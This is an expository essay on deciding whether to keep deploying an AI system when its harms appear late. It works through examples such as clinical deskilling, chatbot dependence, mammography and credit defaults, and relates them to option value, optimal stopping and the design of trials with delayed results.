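# Myopic and forward-looking decisions on deploying AI when harm appears late

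## The decision problem and an example with numbers

An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide repeatedly whether to keep using it. A hospital with a tool that reads scans, or a bank with a model that scores loan applicants, can deploy the system fully, pilot it on a few cases, pause it or withdraw it, and can usually revise that choice the next month. The benefits, such as faster work or satisfied users, tend to appear at once, but some of the harm becomes visible only after a lag. Under this delayed harm feedback, the organisation has to decide on next month's use before it knows all the effects of this month's.

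Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied decisions like this for decades, mostly outside AI, such as when to stop a drug trial whose results are still coming in. Much of what they found depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. A decision-maker following a myopic rule chooses what looks best for the current period and ignores later consequences. Under a forward-looking rule, they consider that later decisions will use what they learn in the meantime.

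*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about AI systems that might disempower humanity, but its account of the deployment decision applies more widely. Carlsmith splits the decision into the decision-makers' beliefs about the system and the costs and benefits they consider. The alternatives to deployment he lists are running more tests, redesigning or retraining the system, and scrapping the project. He also notes that people may profit in the short term from a system that does harm later. For simplicity, he treats deployment as a single moment, though he grants that it is sometimes a series of decisions, each giving the system somewhat more influence. A delay before harm appears matters most when there is a series of decisions, because each one must be made before the results of the last few are known.

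### Harms that appear late

Loss of skill is one such harm. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15 per cent faster, and in the early months every performance figure was good. After a few months some clinicians remarked that their intuition was "rusting". Around month six the complaints became more concrete, and by month nine at least three dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the dose plans) admitted that they had become slower at planning by hand. Skill fades gradually through disuse, and the loss stays hidden while the tool is running. The evidence is mostly testimony, plus an informal exercise with a couple of planners, and the study had no comparison group.

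Studies of colonoscopy give firmer numbers, but they conflict. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a before-and-after study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after routine AI use. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use and found no significant change after the AI was removed. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI use and 27.2 per cent after it, while inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial does not rule out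 a modest loss. A hospital deciding about such a tool needs to use probabilities because the harm may not exist.

Emotional dependence appears late because it builds up through repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, rose by about two points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The conversations had no discernible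 benefit for psychosocial health over the month. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would go on liking the system and missed the rise in separation distress, most of which came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

Four weeks is a short time for this kind of harm to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people in person. The associations are small and the study is observational, so it may be that people whose social lives are already shrinking turn to chatbots.

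A wrong decision about a patient or a borrower comes to light late for a different reason: nobody can check it when it is made. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard double reading, and its early results covered detection and workload. Sánchez reports that readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. Those figures could not include the cancers that readers missed. Missed cancers surface later as interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) define in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two rounds or within two years of the last one. The later results were also good, as there were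 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

Credit outcomes also appear late. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) follows banking rules under which a borrower counts as defaulting if certain events occur within the next 12 months, so a lender must wait a year to confirm that a borrower did not default. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for loan outcomes at 12 to 36 months, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud. Relying on old loans in the meantime is risky. In *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026), models trained only on mature loan cohorts typically predicted less than a quarter of the defaults that followed prediction dates between 2006 and 2012.

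### Three delays

These cases mix up three lags, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

The first lag runs from use to harm. At the radiation clinic, one month with the tool probably damaged nobody's skills, because the damage took many months of disuse. During this lag, the harm may still be avoidable. One clinician in the study by Ehsan and colleagues stayed in practice by making at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist started a weekly bet in which the team tried to predict the tool's output before running it.

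The second lag runs from harm to discovery. A missed cancer does harm on the day of the reading but is discovered later. Better measurement can shorten this lag if people measure the right thing. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without when researchers validated it externally. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harms and benefits can also be discovered at different rates. The model of deployment decisions in Lehner and Yeo's *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes a separate probability that anyone ever notices what the AI changed. In their radiology example, the clinic documents 80 per cent of the cancers that a doctor missed because of the AI, but 1 per cent of those that a doctor found thanks to it. Harm from chatbots is hard to attribute because many other things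 influence users' lives. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that long-term evidence generally emerges after model development and rarely informs it.

The third lag, from discovery to action, can be very short when the harm is vivid. In autumn 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Roughly a week earlier, as Lehner and Yeo recount, a report had shown that Cruise's cars had 94 per cent fewer at-fault accidents than comparable human-driven taxis. California still withdrew Cruise's licence, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere. Action takes longer when the harm builds up slowly. When a physicist at the radiation clinic called for protected time to practise manual planning, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

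The first two lags together make up the blind period, the time between a use of the system and when the outcome of that use can be known. During this period, uses whose outcomes nobody has observed yet accumulate in the pipeline. A slow response adds to the damage because use continues after the first bad result arrives.

### The example and its terms

In this example with invented numbers, a decision-maker chooses at the start of each month, for 24 months, whether to use an AI system. Each month of use brings a benefit of 1. The probability that the system is harmful is 0.2. If it is harmful, each month of use causes harm of 20, which appears six months later. If it is safe, use causes no harm. The result of use in month 1 therefore arrives just before the choice for month 7 and shows with certainty whether the system is harmful. The example combines the first two delays into a single blind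 period of six months and sets the third to zero.

The state is everything that affects what happens next, whether or not the decision-maker knows it. In this example, it consists of whether the system is harmful, which month it is and which effects of past use have yet to appear. The belief is the probability that the decision-maker assigns to the unknown part of the state, here the probability that the system is harmful, which starts at 0.2. The action is what the decision-maker does in a month, which in this example is either to use the system or to leave it idle. A pilot is therefore a short period of use followed by a wait.

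The payoff is benefit minus harm, so it depends on whose benefit and harm are counted. In Lehner and Yeo's illustration, AI support raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40, but the clinic's expected value falls to 0.15 when it includes the blame for discovered AI errors. The running example counts all harm, regardless of who bears it.

The horizon is the number of periods over which the decision-maker chooses, here 24 months. Harm that appears after month 24 still counts if use within the 24 months caused it. Discounting gives later payoffs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, a harm six months away would count at about 94 per cent of its size. The example uses no discounting.

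*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows how much discounting can matter when a manager chooses how much a worker should use AI. The state is the worker's skill, the action is the share *u* of work done with AI, and the payoff is productivity. Skill drifts towards (1 − *u*) times the worker's potential, so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half their potential skill. The productivity gain comes first and the loss of skill later. If the tool helps novices and experts equally and potential skill is 1, the manager adopts the tool once its skill-independent gain exceeds κ/(δ + κ), where κ is the speed at which skill adjusts and δ is the manager's discount rate. But long-run productivity stays lower than it would be without AI until that gain exceeds (2δ + κ)/(δ + κ). With κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the two thresholds are 0.75 and 1.25. With δ = 0.3 they are 0.5 and 1.5, so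 the more impatient manager adopts weaker tools, and the range of gains for which adoption leaves a lasting loss is twice as wide.

That manager knows exactly how fast skill erodes. Someone who does not know whether the harm exists can use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the decision-maker uses the system from month 1, no harm can appear before the choice for month 7, whether the system is harmful or safe. Half a year without complaints is therefore no evidence of safety, and the probability that the system is harmful stays at 0.2. If the first result then shows no harm, that probability drops to zero, because a harmful system would certainly have shown harm. If a harmful system showed harm only half the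 time, the same result would leave 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "harmful" and 0.8 for "safe", and the probability that the system is harmful would fall to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

Information comes from using the system more (learning by doing) and from the passage of time (learning by waiting). The example requires one month of use and then five months of waiting, months 2 to 6. Using the system during the wait adds to the pipeline without producing the answer any sooner.

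### Two myopic rules and a forward-looking one

Here, "myopic" describes the decision-maker. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, for a way of training an AI agent on immediate rewards so that it has no incentive to set up multi-step exploits.

A myopic policy is usually defined as one that maximises only the payoff of the next action. This definition is ambiguous when harm appears late, because harm that this month's use causes but that appears six months later may or may not count as part of this month's payoff. Under the visible-harm rule, a decision-maker counts only harm that has already appeared and keeps deploying until they see some. In month 1 they count a benefit of 1 and no harm, so they start deploying.

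The one-step rule counts all the harm to be expected from this period's use, whenever it appears, but ignores what the decision-maker could learn and decide later. One month of use brings 1 for certain and a harm of 20 with probability 0.2, so its expected net value is

1 − 0.2 × 20 = 1 − 4 = −3.

A decision-maker who follows the one-step rule therefore leaves the system idle in month 1. An idle system produces no evidence, so the belief stays at 0.2, the sum stays at −3, and the system stays idle every month to the end.

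The forward-looking rule chooses the action with the highest expected total value, given that later decisions will use what the decision-maker has learned by then. The standard way to find that action is backward induction, which starts from the end. In month 24 there is no later decision for new information to improve, so the best action is the one with the higher expected payoff given the decision-maker's belief at that point. Once the best final action is known for every possible belief and pipeline, one can work out the best action in month 23, then in month 22, and so on back to the start. Under this rule, the −3 alone is not enough to reject the system, because the decision-maker weighs that loss from a month's trial against the trial's option value, the gain from keeping a later choice open until more is known. After a single month of use, the decision-maker could choose for months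 7 to 24 knowing whether the system is safe.

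## What short-sighted rules cost, and when they are good enough

### Scores in the running example

A decision-maker who follows the one-step rule never uses the system and scores 0. They avoid all harm but give up two years of benefit from a system that is probably safe.

Under the visible-harm rule, they use the system throughout the six blind months, at an expected −3 each. With probability 0.8 the system then turns out to be safe, and they gain 1 a month for the remaining 18 months. The expected total is

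6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 18 = −18 + 14.4 = −3.6.

They would have done better never to start. They would do better still to use the system in month 1, leave it idle in months 2 to 6, and resume in month 7 if the first result is good:

−3 + 0.8 × 18 = 11.4.

The forward-looking rule recommends this. The five extra months of use under the visible-harm rule reduce the expected payoff by 15. Starting the trial later would not help, because each month of delay lowers the expected payoff by 0.8. Someone who knew the truth from the start would expect 0.8 × 24 = 19.2, which is 7.8 more than the best plan can expect without that knowledge.

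These figures assume that the decision-maker acts on the first result at once. If they need an extra month to react, the visible-harm rule leads to seven months of use before a possible halt and scores 7 × (−3) + 0.8 × 17 = −7.4. The trial plan then has six idle months after the trial and scores −3 + 0.8 × 17 = 10.6. The month's delay lowers the score by 3.8 under the visible-harm rule and by 0.8 under the trial plan.

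If results take *L* months and the decision-maker reacts at once, the visible-harm rule scores 19.2 − 3.8*L* and the trial plan scores 16.2 − 0.8*L*. With a lag of one month both score 15.4, because the system is not used for a further month before the first results arrive. The visible-harm rule does worse than never deploying once the lag exceeds about five months, or about four if reacting takes another month. The trial remains worthwhile up to a lag of 20 months.

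Much also depends on the probability that the system is harmful. The table gives expected totals for the six-month lag and an immediate reaction.

| Plan | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | 21.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible-harm rule | 21.24 | 10.2 | −3.6 | −58.8 |
| One month's trial, then a pause | 18.24 | 15.2 | 11.4 | −3.8 |

Myopia can make a decision-maker too reckless, as under the visible-harm rule, or too cautious, as under the one-step rule. Under the one-step rule, they turn down every system with a probability of harm above 0.05, although a trial is worthwhile up to 0.5. Excessive caution is sometimes worse than recklessness. At a probability of 0.1, the visible-harm rule scores 10.2 and the one-step rule scores 0, because someone who deploys without thinking about the future still learns from the results.

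### When one step is enough

At a probability of harm of 0.02, a month of use is worth 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so a decision-maker following the one-step rule deploys in month 1 and continues. If harm appears before month 7, they become certain of it and stop. No plan does better. Pausing after the first month would give up five months worth 0.6 each, for a total loss of 3 (3.6 if reacting takes an extra month), and they would learn no sooner whether the AI is harmful.

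*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026), a theoretical study of how to divide work between people and AI, compares two options by adding the difference in their immediate performance to the discounted difference in their future value, then subtracting any cost of switching. Someone who follows the one-step rule ignores the future term. This doesn't change their choice when the term is zero or too small to reverse the ranking. The term is zero if the decision-maker can freely change course next month and this month's choice affects neither what they will know by then nor what they will be able to do.

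Months 2 to 6 of the running example meet the stricter condition because further use in those months provides no new information. The one-step rule then gives the right decision at every probability of harm, which is to use the system if the probability is below 0.05 and leave it idle if it is above. The rule can be wrong in month 1, when using the system also provides information.

A more general condition comes from the theory of optimal stopping, which studies when someone watching events unfold should stop for good. The one-step rule there is to stop as soon as stopping now is worth at least as much, in expectation, as continuing for exactly one more period and then stopping. In *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, Chow and Robbins (1961) proved that this rule is optimal in what they called the monotone case, under certain regularity conditions. A problem is monotone if, once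 the comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping in every later period, whatever happens in between.

Their own example is a search in which someone draws offers one at a time, pays for each draw, and keeps the best offer when they stop. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.02. Another draw is then worth its cost only while the best offer is below 0.8. Because the best offer never falls and the cost never drops, a searcher who has reached 0.8 will never again have a reason to continue, and looking further ahead would not change their decision.

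The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves the result by backward induction when there is a fixed last period, as in the 24-month example. Suppose that the one-step comparison favours stopping now, and therefore in all later periods. In the last period but one, the one-step comparison is the full comparison, so stopping is optimal. The period before it is then also a one-step problem, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Without a last period, the result can fail. If the payoff for stopping shrinks from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, but the payoff for never stopping is 2, someone following the one-step rule stops at once and receives 1. Statisticians have long relied on the monotone case, and *The Monotone Case Approach* (2017) notes that the solutions of some more recent stopping problems rest directly on it.

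For an AI system, "stopping" means permanent withdrawal. At a probability of harm of 0.02, the example is monotone because only a bad result can make the next month of use unattractive, and no later news can make it attractive again once the system has certainly caused harm. At 0.2, the example is not monotone, because the one-step comparison favours withdrawal in month 1 but would favour use in month 7 after a good result. Monotonicity fails whenever good news could justify using a system that does not seem worth using today, and delayed feedback about harm means waiting longer for such news. Monotonicity is sufficient for the one-step rule to be right, but not necessary. At 0.6, good news could also reverse the comparison, but it is too unlikely and would come too late to justify a trial, so the one-step rule is still right.

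The same textbook chapter shows which of the rule's recommendations one can trust outside the monotone case. If looking one step ahead favours continuing, continuing is optimal, because at least one plan that continues does better than stopping now. But a recommendation to stop may be premature, so the rule errs by leading people to take the final step too soon. In the running example, leaving the system idle is in effect the final step, because an idle system produces no evidence that could change the decision. The error there is excessive caution, but it is recklessness where the final step is an irrevocable commitment to deploy.

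Looking slightly further ahead may not help. A decision-maker in month 1 who plans nine months ahead still rejects the trial, since they expect to lose 3 and then gain 0.8 in each of three months. Planning ten months ahead adds another month of gains, which gives the trial a net gain of 0.2. The planning horizon has to cover the blind period and enough time afterwards to make up the loss. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a similar case, in which a statistician pays a small sum for each observation used to estimate an average rate. If they look only one or two observations ahead, they take none. But taking one observation and then, depending on its value, either stopping or continuing to the forty-first is better than taking none.

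The stopping literature treats stopping as final. Under that assumption, the organisation's only choices at a probability of 0.2 would be never to deploy the system, which is worth 0, or to run it through the whole blind period, which is worth −3.6. Never deploying would then be right. The trial is worth 11.4 only because the organisation can switch the system off while waiting and on again afterwards.

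### Option value and irreversibility

Economists studied the same problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, asked when to develop natural land if the development is irreversible. The simplest version of their model has two periods. A planner either develops the land now, which also settles its use in the second period, or preserves it and decides again later. When making the first decision, the planner knows the benefits only for the first period.

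Suppose that they will have learned tomorrow's benefits by the time they decide again. If they preserve the land now, they can pick whichever use turns out to be better, so the later payoff is on average E[max(*P*, *D*)], where *P* and *D* are the uncertain future benefits of preservation and development and E stands for the expected value. A planner who ignores future learning compares averages instead and credits preservation with only max(E[*P*], E[*D*]). The difference is the option value:

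E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

Option value cannot be negative, because choosing the better use in each case does at least as well as fixing one use for all cases. It does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher (1997) remarks in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it.

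In a variant of the running example, the probability of harm is 0.02 and deployment is permanent, so an organisation that starts cannot stop before month 24. Another organisation's trial will show just before month 7 whether the system is safe. Deploying now is worth 24 × 0.6 = 14.4, while waiting for the result is worth 0.98 × 18 = 17.64, so waiting is better. A decision-maker who ignores the coming result values the last 18 months at 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 and thinks waiting would only give up the first six months, worth 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. They therefore deploy, and miss an option value of 17.64 − 10.8 = 6.84.

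If they can stop at any time, deploying at once is better than waiting. They collect the 3.6 and can still react to the news in month 7, for a total of 21.24. The uncertainty and the news are the same in both cases, so the extra value of waiting comes from irreversibility, because only a permanent deployment would keep them from acting on the news.

An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the three ingredients of this value. Fisher adds that learning and flexibility depend on each other: postponing a decision is worthwhile because one learns in the meantime, and what one learns is valuable because one can still choose.

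Economists also use the term for a quantity from the theory of investment. Fisher argued that the environmental concept is formally equivalent to the option to postpone an investment that Dixit and Pindyck had analysed. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The environmental version measures the value of learning for someone who preserves the land, which is 6.84 in the example. The investment version measures the net value of preservation when learning is possible, which is 6.84 − 3.6 = 3.24 after subtracting the cost of waiting. A manager who decides to wait based only on the larger figure could wait too long.

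Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, quantify the land problem using a partly hypothetical case of a remote tract in Mexico where a wild relative of maize grows. The plant grows back every year, and breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop. Under their assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, with a 25 per cent chance that preservation would yield any benefit at all. The option value was still $0.328 billion. A myopic planner would develop the tract for any advantage today, whereas a forward-looking one would require an advantage of more than $0.328 billion. Option value therefore makes an irreversible step harder to justify but does not rule it out, as Arrow and Fisher themselves insisted.

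Applying this to AI requires knowing what deployment makes irreversible. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. A tool inside an organisation is easier to switch off, but Heydari points out that giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill to do it, as with the radiation planners who had become slower at manual work. Harm that has been set in motion but has not yet appeared is also irreversible. The one-step rule already counts that harm, but it omits the loss of later choices.

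The source of the information also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that we learn by waiting. The economist A. Myrick Freeman considered a case in which only development produces the information. Replying to him in *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company that does not know whether there is oil off the Californian coast has to drill exploratory wells to find out. But Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were not typical of environmental decisions, since a biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone building on its habitat.

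Some evidence about AI systems can be gathered before release, while other evidence may come only from use. The four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues produced evidence that a developer could use without having released anything. A hospital that wants to know whether its own staff will lose their skills over a year may have to use the tool to find out. The running example resembles the hospital's case. In such cases, the amount of use needed to get the information is decisive, as Fisher and Hanemann stressed. The example assumes that a single month is enough, which is the most favorable assumption for a short trial. A pilot at reduced scale may provide less information.

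Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices or for benefits that rise in proportion to development. Deployment is usually a matter of degree, and later economists found conditions under which the prospect of learning need not make people hold back when the choice is continuous. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that several of these conditions had been misread. When the conditions hold, better prospects of learning are guaranteed to favour flexibility, but the effect can also occur when they fail. They discuss two real exceptions, which they consider special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. Their judgement concerns typical economic problems, so for a particular AI deployment one would have to check how benefits and harms grow with use.

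### How much planning ahead is worth

The running example was built to make the trial attractive, so its figure of 11.4 is weak evidence of how much short-sighted rules lose elsewhere. Heydari calculates the gap between short-sighted and forward-looking rules in two invented settings.

In the smaller one, a person and an AI handle a series of cases of 25 equally likely types. The AI solves 20 types and always fails on the other five, its blind spots. At the start, the person can solve ten of the types that the AI solves and one of the blind spots. For each case, a manager chooses between AI-led and independent work. In AI-led work, the person uses the AI's answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time. In independent work, the person tries the case first and the pair then combine their answers. This lets them also solve the blind spots that the person has mastered, but it carries an effort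 penalty of 0.06. Independent work also gives the person a 50 per cent chance of mastering any new type that comes up, while AI-led work teaches them nothing about the blind spots.

For the first case, AI-led work is worth 0.80 and independent work is worth 0.80 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.78, so a myopic manager chooses AI-led work. The person then learns no further blind spots, so the comparison is the same in every later case. The one-step rule leads to the same trap in the running example.

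Over 30 cases, with later ones slightly discounted, the myopic manager expects 18.181 correct answers net of effort. A manager who follows the best possible plan, watching what the person learns and adjusting, expects 18.532, a gain of 0.351, or about 2 per cent. A manager who commits in advance to the best fixed schedule, independent work on every case, expects 18.524, so watching and adjusting adds only 0.008.

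Nearly all the gain therefore comes from recognizing at the start that practice will be worthwhile. After that, the best choice rarely depends on how the learning goes. Independent work becomes worthwhile even on the myopic comparison if the person masters another blind spot, and it is still worth trying until few cases remain if they don't. Adjusting the choice helps when the person has learned nothing new near the end, because the manager can then switch back and save 0.02 per case. With five cases left, this applies to only about one run in eight.

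The result depends on the horizon. Over 60 cases, the gap between myopic and full planning grows to 1.235, or about 4 per cent, and adjusting the plan along the way adds almost nothing. Over 14 cases, there is too little time for a firm commitment to practice to be worthwhile, so the best fixed schedule is the myopic choice of AI-led work throughout. The best plan overall is to try independent work and give it up if the person does not learn soon enough. This gains only 0.020 over the myopic choice, all of it from adjusting.

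In Heydari's main model, adjusting is worth much more. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, and a case succeeds only if an AI gets three separate stages right. An expert can review one stage of one case per period. A review may correct the error, improve the expert and improve the AI at that stage. The best calendar fixed in advance yields 26.621 successful cases, after discounting and subtracting the cost of reviews. The best adaptive plan yields 29.151, or 9.5 per cent more. Each AI improves at a partly random pace, so the stage that most needs the next review can't be known in advance. When Heydari switches off the AI's learning but keeps the expert's, the advantage of adapting falls below 0.001.

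A forward-looking plan can be simple to carry out. Heydari derived a rule of thumb by inspecting the optimal plan: review the stage with the least accurate AI, break ties in favour of the more capable expert, and stop when no AI can improve further. This rule keeps 99.998 per cent of the optimal plan's gain over the calendar.

The running example is closer to the main model. At a probability of harm of 0.2, every month of use has a negative expected value, so the best schedule fixed in advance is never to deploy. All of the 11.4 comes from responding to the trial's result. A fixed plan captures little of the value of looking ahead when it is unknown whether a system is harmful at all. It may capture most of that value when the effects of use are fairly predictable, as with practice and skill. Heydari's figures, however, come from assumed learning rates. The manager in both models can also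 see current abilities immediately, so the figures do not measure how much value would be lost to a blind period.

### People facing late feedback

All the rules so far assume that the decision-maker knows how the system behaves and draws the right conclusion when a result arrives. Experiments suggest that people find this difficult. In the late 1980s John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, studied players of the "beer game", a simulated supply chain in which goods arrive some time after a player orders them. Players paid too little attention to orders they had placed but not yet received, so they kept ordering while stocks were low and later ended up with far too much. Sterman called such errors misperceptions of feedback. A decision-maker who follows the visible-harm rule overlooks the pipeline in a similar way. However, a player can look up past orders, while the harm from past use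 of an AI system may be unknown.

A newer paper, *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), reports an experiment on what people change after they see a bad result. Participants played a naval battle game in which they divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, each time with recommendations from an AI defence adviser and an AI attack adviser, and saw their final score at the end. Thirty video game players took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, with six games each.

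In this game, scores depended mainly on the timing of defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy appeared. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late. They switched much less often after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference). Many who had done badly with a middling defensive strategy stayed close to it. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision, and suggest that holding back the attack felt like the natural way to protect the carrier.

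Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after large gains, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.043). The difference was not significant with milder definitions of good and bad games.

The experiment shows less about delay than its title suggests. No group received immediate feedback, so it is unclear how much of the misdirected correction came from the delay rather than from time pressure, changing difficulty or having two advisers. Players could also follow a running score. The best strategy was the one that happened to score highest in these games. The published analysis leaves out the players' own explanations of what went wrong.

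If the finding holds more widely, it weakens an assumption that favours every plan in the running example. The example assumes that the first bad result shows the system is the cause, and that the organisation then stops using it. A hospital whose clinicians slow down after a year with an AI tool could as easily blame staffing, training or a change in patient mix, and adjust one of those while still using the tool. Each month spent correcting the wrong thing adds another month of harm that will appear later. With the example's figures, each month of continued use of a harmful system brings a net loss of 19, more than the 11.4 that the trial was expected to gain.

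## Approving a system when trial outcomes arrive late

In the running example, one month of use is enough to show whether the system is harmful. Real trials are rarely that conclusive, so whoever approves a system has to choose how long to test it. Two changes add this choice to the example. First, a harmful system now does harm in only half of its months, at random, but twice as much each time, so the expected harm is still 20 a month. Second, the organisation can run a pilot that provides as much information as full use would, at a tenth of the scale, benefit and harm. After the pilot, the organisation waits for every result, then either approves the system for the rest of the 24 months or rejects it permanently.

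Each pilot month has an expected value of −0.3. One clean month lowers the probability that the system is harmful from 0.2 to 0.11, and a second lowers it to 0.06. Full use is worthwhile only below 0.05, so a pilot of one or two months costs something and cannot change the decision. A pilot of *n* months, with *n* at least three, is worth

−0.3*n* + (19 − *n*) × (0.8 − 3.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

After the wait, 19 − *n* months remain. In each remaining month, the organisation expects to gain 0.8 from the possibility that the system is safe and to lose 3.8 × 0.5ⁿ from the possibility that a harmful system passed the pilot by luck. The best pilot length is five months, with an expected value of 8.0, compared with 4.3 for three months and 7.1 for seven. At full scale, the expected loss from each month of testing would be ten times as large, and no length of test would be worthwhile.

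The organisation has to fix the pilot's length at five months before it starts, because the first result arrives after the pilot ends. With a shorter lag, results would arrive during the pilot, and the organisation could use them to end it early. Statisticians who design clinical trials have developed the most detailed theory of this choice.

### A model of trials with late results

Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, consider a trial that compares a new treatment with the standard one. Patients enter in pairs, one for each treatment, and each pair costs *c*. The outcome of a pair is the difference in net benefit between the two treatments, measured in money. Outcomes have variance σ² and an unknown mean *W*. After the trial, someone chooses the treatment for *P* future patients. Switching to the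 new one costs *I*, so it is worthwhile if *PW* exceeds *I*.

The decision-maker starts with a rough estimate of *W*, which counts as *n*₀ imaginary pairs already observed. Each real outcome adds one to the count, and the current estimate, μ, is the average over the imaginary and real pairs. A decision-maker who starts with a stronger estimate, meaning a larger *n*₀, therefore needs more evidence to change it.

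The model measures the delay, τ, as a number of pairs. If outcomes take a year, τ is 907 for a trial that enrols 907 pairs a year and 23 for one that enrols 23. Once the pipeline has filled up, τ is the number of enrolled pairs whose outcomes are still unknown when the trial decides to stop.

The trial has up to three stages. In stage I, the trial only recruits until τ pairs have entered, because no outcomes have arrived yet. In stage II, it keeps recruiting while outcomes from earlier pairs arrive, and the decision-maker updates the estimate after each outcome. In stage III, recruitment has stopped and cannot restart, and the remaining outcomes arrive. The decision-maker chooses a treatment only after all outcomes have arrived.

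Stopping is therefore worth more than an immediate choice between the treatments would suggest. Suppose that *u* outcomes are still in the pipeline and that the current estimate rests on *n* pairs, imaginary and real. The final estimate, *Z*, will probably differ from μ. Seen from the moment of stopping, it has mean μ and variance σ²*u*/(*n*(*n* + *u*)). The value of stopping and waiting is

*G*(μ, *t*) = E[max(*PZ* − *I*, 0)],

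where *t* is the number of pairs recruited so far. The maximum appears because the decision-maker will switch only if the final estimate justifies it. This is the option value of the land problem again, with the pipeline as the source of the news. If waiting matters in itself, *G* also has to be discounted for the delay.

In stage II, the decision-maker compares *G* with the value of recruiting one more pair and then continuing in the best way. The Bellman equation, which puts backward induction into one line, is

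*B*(μ, *t*) = max{*G*(μ, *t*), −*c* + E[*B*(μ′, *t* + 1)]}.

Here *B* is the value of the best plan from now on and μ′ is the estimate after the next outcome arrives. When the decision-maker pays to enter a new pair, the outcome that arrives is from the pair that entered τ pairs earlier. Discounting reduces the last term. If the benefit to the trial's own participants counts, as it does in the running example, the decision-maker adds μ to the value of continuing.

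No outcomes arrive in stage I, so μ′ equals μ and the decision-maker can just as well choose the number of pairs at the start. They either stop at some number below τ and wait for the outcomes, or continue into stage II.

The best plan depends on the initial estimate. The decision-maker adopts the new treatment at once if the estimate is very favourable and rejects it at once if it is very unfavourable (the "no trial" region). Near the break-even point, where evidence is most likely to change the decision, a sequential trial is best because it continues into stage II and stops when the results are clear enough. Between these regions, there may be a range of estimates for which a fixed-size trial that ends within stage I is best.

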